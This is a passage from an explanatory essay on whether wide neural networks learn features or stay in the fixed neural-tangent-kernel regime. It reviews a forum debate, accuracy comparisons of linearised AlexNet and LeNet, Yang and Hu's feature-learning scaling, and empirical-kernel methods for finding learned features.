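Each change has the same sign as the unit's effect on the output, so all the contributions are positive. With a hundred times as many units, each has to change only a tenth as much.

Jacot and colleagues proved that activations in deeper networks also change by an amount proportional to 1/√n over any fixed length of training. The proof does not give the constant of proportionality. For the 480 units of mixed3b, 1/√480 is about 0.05, but this doesn't imply that training changed their activations by only 5%.

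### The argument from a car detector

A forum post, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, uses this result to argue that networks with middle-layer detectors for things as complex as cars are not in the fixed-feature regime. (GP stands for Gaussian process, which here describes an infinitely wide random network with only its last layer trained.) If intermediate units don't change, a car detector in a middle layer must already be there before training, which the post considers extremely unlikely.

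The argument is sound, but the chance that a random layer contains a unit with the right signs depends on its width. By the earlier estimate for the curve circuit, a layer of 480 random units would contain about 0.03 such units on average, and a layer of a million would contain about 61. Units also change less during training in wider layers, so the argument is most convincing at ordinary widths, where the theory is least exact.

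The strength of the evidence against fixed features also depends on how strictly researchers define a detector. Even untrained networks contain units that pass a loose test for faces, so a car unit that passed only a loose test would be weak evidence.

For some networks, we don't need to estimate the odds. Bau and colleagues saw object detectors appear in AlexNet during training, so those units must have changed.

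### Can combinations of units change?

In the comments, the user johnswentworth first objected that the poster had only analysed one training step. The poster pointed to the proof by Jacot and colleagues, which covers longer training, and johnswentworth accepted it. A harder objection to answer was that circuits researchers often study combinations of units, and a combination might change a lot even if each unit barely does.

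The poster replied that adding up units also adds up their starting activations, which would hide the change. If we add 100 of the layer's 10,000 units, with signs chosen so that their changes reinforce each other, the total change is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The starting activations, with the same signs, are 100 random values of +1 or −1. Their sum typically has a magnitude of about 10, so the change is fairly small by comparison.

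But the reply fails if we add all 10,000 units in this way, because the sum then changes by 100, and the starting sum is typically about 100 as well. The poster conceded that combinations that follow the derivatives of the output change substantially, and suspected, without a proof, that no others do. A random direction in the layer would still change very little.

Jacot and colleagues had similarly noted in 2018 that the changes in individual activations shrink with width but together have a significant effect, which lets the lower layers learn. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) goes further and defines features for this regime that change during training and are built from many vanishingly small contributions.

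The fixed-feature theory could allow a direction for "car" to emerge in a layer through small changes spread across all the units, if the network has an output for cars, but it doesn't allow one ordinary unit to turn into a car detector. Well-tested single units are therefore better evidence against the theory than directions found by a sparse autoencoder, even if directions better describe what a layer represents.

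johnswentworth also wanted someone to apply the methods of circuits research to an actual kernel model. The poster suggested computing the kernel of a finite network at the start, solving for the weights that fit the training data, and examining the resulting activations. This would be a useful control for circuits research, because it would show how many apparent detectors people find in a network whose units have had little opportunity to learn. The infinitely wide version has no individual units to examine, since researchers usually calculate its kernel directly from a formula.

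### Reusing a trained network

A fixed kernel also limits what a network can carry over from one task to another. Suppose a network learned to output 1 for images with eyes, and a new task requires −1 for the same images. With a fixed kernel, only the old output carries over. The earlier training is then a handicap, because the output has to change by −2 instead of the −1 an untrained network would need. A network with a hidden eye detector could reverse the sign of the weight leading out of it.

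johnswentworth pointed out that a better starting output could still speed up training or influence which solution the network finds. The poster agreed that some transfer was possible, but only if eyes were related to the output in the same way in both tasks.

Researchers often discard the old output layer, which removes even this advantage. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that earlier training then gives no benefit in the kernel limit, whether a single layer or a deep network replaces the old layer. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the result to adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each weight.

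Hidden features do change in real vision networks. In the transfer experiments on ImageNet, layers trained on other classes did better than random ones, although part of the gap came from failed training. This evidence doesn't depend on interpreting individual units.

### How accurate is the linear model?

The most direct test is to train a network's linear approximation and compare it with the network. Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) did this with AlexNet and the much smaller convolutional network LeNet in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network*. They used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs of ten kinds of snake, and also tested wider versions of both networks.

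| Network and images | Width | Ordinary network | Linear model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | standard | 99.2% | 93.2% | 6.0 |
| LeNet, digits | 60 times | 99.4% | 98.9% | 0.5 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | standard | 62.5% | 42.3% | 20.2 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 60 times | 78.8% | 65.6% | 13.2 |
| AlexNet, snakes | standard | 53.8% | 35.2% | 18.6 |
| AlexNet, snakes | 4 times | 57.0% | 39.2% | 17.8 |

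In the forum exchange, the poster cited gaps of 0.5, 13 and 18 points as evidence that features matter more on harder tasks, and johnswentworth found this moderately convincing. Those figures come from the widened networks, and at standard width the gap is slightly larger on CIFAR-10 than on the snakes. The comparison also mixes two networks and two degrees of widening, and the snake test had only 500 images. The results support a clear difference between digits and photographs, but not a steady increase with task difficulty.

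Samarin, Roth and Belius (2022) gave better evidence for the trend in the published version of the study, *Feature learning and random features in standard finite-width convolutional neural networks*. They added modified versions of the digit images and found that the gap grew as the task became harder. Learned features mattered less as width increased, which agrees with the theory. In one case, a wide linear model beat the ordinary network at standard width.

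The gap doesn't measure feature learning alone, because the linear models also fitted their training images poorly. At standard width, linear AlexNet classified only 54.7% of its training snake images correctly. Linear LeNet had about 60,000 weights to fit 500,000 values (ten outputs for each of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images), so it could fail to fit them even with good features.

Methods that compute the infinite-width kernel directly avoid this shortage of weights. Samarin and colleagues list one such comparison, in which a 21-layer convolutional network reached 83.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its kernel reached 77.1%. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues found in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* that kernels did worse than ordinary convolutional networks but better than ordinary fully connected ones. A network whose features change can therefore be less accurate than a kernel with fixed features.

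*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) argues that the kernel regime is a poor justification for methods meant for practical networks. The accuracy results for convolutional networks on photographs are consistent with this, but they don't show which features the kernel lacks or that any single unit provides them.

### A wide network whose features do change

Infinite width doesn't require fixed features. In the example with two widths, suppose we divide the sum by n instead of √n and make the training steps larger to compensate:

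| | 100 units | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each activation on the output | ±0.01 | ±0.0001 |
| Change in each activation | ±1 | ±1 |
| Total change in output | 1 | 1 |

Each unit has less influence on the output, so its activation has to change more to produce the same effect. Activations that started at 1 end at 0 or 2, no matter how wide the layer is.

Yang and Hu analysed a family of rules for scaling a network's initial weights and learning rate with its width. They proved that if a rule in this family keeps training stable and lets the output change, then in the limit of infinite width, either the last hidden layer's activations still change during training or training follows a fixed kernel. The theorem covers fully connected networks with certain smooth activation functions, trained for a length of time that doesn't grow with width.

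The default scaling leads to the kernel limit if the step size is small enough to keep training stable. Yang and Hu stress that this doesn't mean ordinary finite-width networks fail to learn features. They propose a different scaling, maximal update, under which all layers keep learning as the network widens.

They tested their infinitely wide networks on two tasks that depend on learned features. One was to learn numerical representations of words and use them to complete analogies. In the kernel limit, the representations of US cities and states were essentially random, but in the feature-learning limit the two groups separated. The other task was to recognise handwritten characters from a few examples. On both tasks, the feature-learning limit did better than the kernel limit and the finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as they became wider. The networks were very simple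 because the limit is hard to compute. According to the poster, the scaling differs from common practice.

A car detector is therefore evidence against only one way of taking the infinite-width limit. Yang and Hu's definition of "feature learning" requires only that the activations change by a fixed amount, so the new features need not be useful. They proved that the similarities between inputs then change too, which means training has done more than rotate the layer. But the change could reflect the statistics of the images rather than the labels, as in the first layers that Maennel and colleagues trained on random labels.

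A late layer can also produce new activations without learning anything itself, as in the layer-resetting experiments. We can't tell from a car detector in the middle of a network whether every later layer has adapted to the task.

### How many units should specialise?

More recently, researchers have developed theories to predict what form feature learning will take. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2026) compares three possibilities for a layer's units: they can remain random, they can all become more sensitive to a feature while still varying randomly, or a few can specialise in it. The theory estimates how much training data each pattern would require and predicts that the one requiring the least will appear.

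One of their examples is a network with two hidden layers and d random numbers as input. The correct output is a cubic function of one particular combination of those inputs. If neither hidden layer learns features, the required data grows as d³. If the first hidden layer stays random but M of the N units in the second specialise in the right combination, the cost is roughly

M · d + N/M.

The first term is the cost of specialising M units, and the second falls as more units carry the feature. For d = 50 and N = 200, this gives:

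| Specialised units | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| 0, with fixed features | 125,000 |
| 1 | 250 |
| 2 | 200 |
| 4 | 250 |

The cost is lowest when M = √(N/d), which is 2 here. The other 198 units can remain random. These costs omit constant factors, so their growth matters more than their exact values. Fixed features would have a lower cost than this pattern only if N exceeded roughly d⁵, or more than 300 million units.

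In experiments with a single hidden layer, the number of specialised units grew in proportion to √(N/d), as the theory predicts. In networks with two hidden layers, widening the first layer moved the specialised units from the first to the second, also as predicted. This kind of theory is more useful for circuits research than one that only predicts whether features change, because it explains how a layer could contain a few very specific units among many that look random. Neither kind of unit would then have to be typical of the whole layer.

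The tests used small networks and mostly artificial data. The theory describes networks trained for a long time with added random noise, and it doesn't yet cover convolutional networks in general. It also leaves out interactions between many features, including superposition, so it can't predict how many of InceptionV1's units should detect dogs.

### Finding features in a trained kernel

The argument against kernel models applies to a kernel that stays fixed at initialization. Researchers can also compute K from the final weights, after training has changed it. This version is often called the empirical kernel, and it sometimes closely approximates what the trained network computes. Lin (2026), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, used it to look for features already known from other work.

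Lin computed K for every pair of examples and extracted its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every example, and its eigenvalue measures how much the eigenvector contributes to K. If an eigenvector corresponds to a feature, its numbers should match that feature's strength in each example.

The first test used the small networks from *Toy Models of Superposition*, with 50 features and 10 or 40 hidden units. The eigenvalues dropped sharply after the fiftieth, and the leading eigenvectors matched the features almost one to one. To recover the less important features, Lin had to adjust the weight the kernel gave each one. The test was also easier than a test on a classifier would be, because K is built from the derivatives of the outputs and these networks have a separate output for every feature.

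In the second test, a network learned to add two numbers from 0 to 28 and give the remainder after division by 29. The known solution uses sines and cosines of the inputs and of their sum. Lin found two groups of 56 eigenvectors. One group matched the sines and cosines of the separate inputs, scoring 27.54 out of a possible 28 for one of the inputs, compared with 1.83 for random vectors. But this group was already visible before training. Lin traced it to the way the network receives its inputs, which makes two examples similar in the first layer's kernel only if they share a number.

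The other group matched waves for the sum and difference of the inputs, with a score of 26.53 for the sum. It emerged as a distinct group only when the network suddenly began to answer new examples correctly. Both groups contain meaningful features, and both would have looked learned without the untrained network's kernel for comparison. But the first group came from the structure of the data and the network, so only the second is clear evidence of learning.

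Lin also recovered the expected waves from a small transformer, but did not test any vision networks. Two 2022 studies that Lin cites visualised kernel eigenvectors in small image networks. If Lin's method works on larger image networks, it could identify learned features without assuming that each belongs to a single unit, because an eigenvector describes how the output depends on many weights at once. In the toy networks, Lin recovered features even when superposition had spread them over several units.
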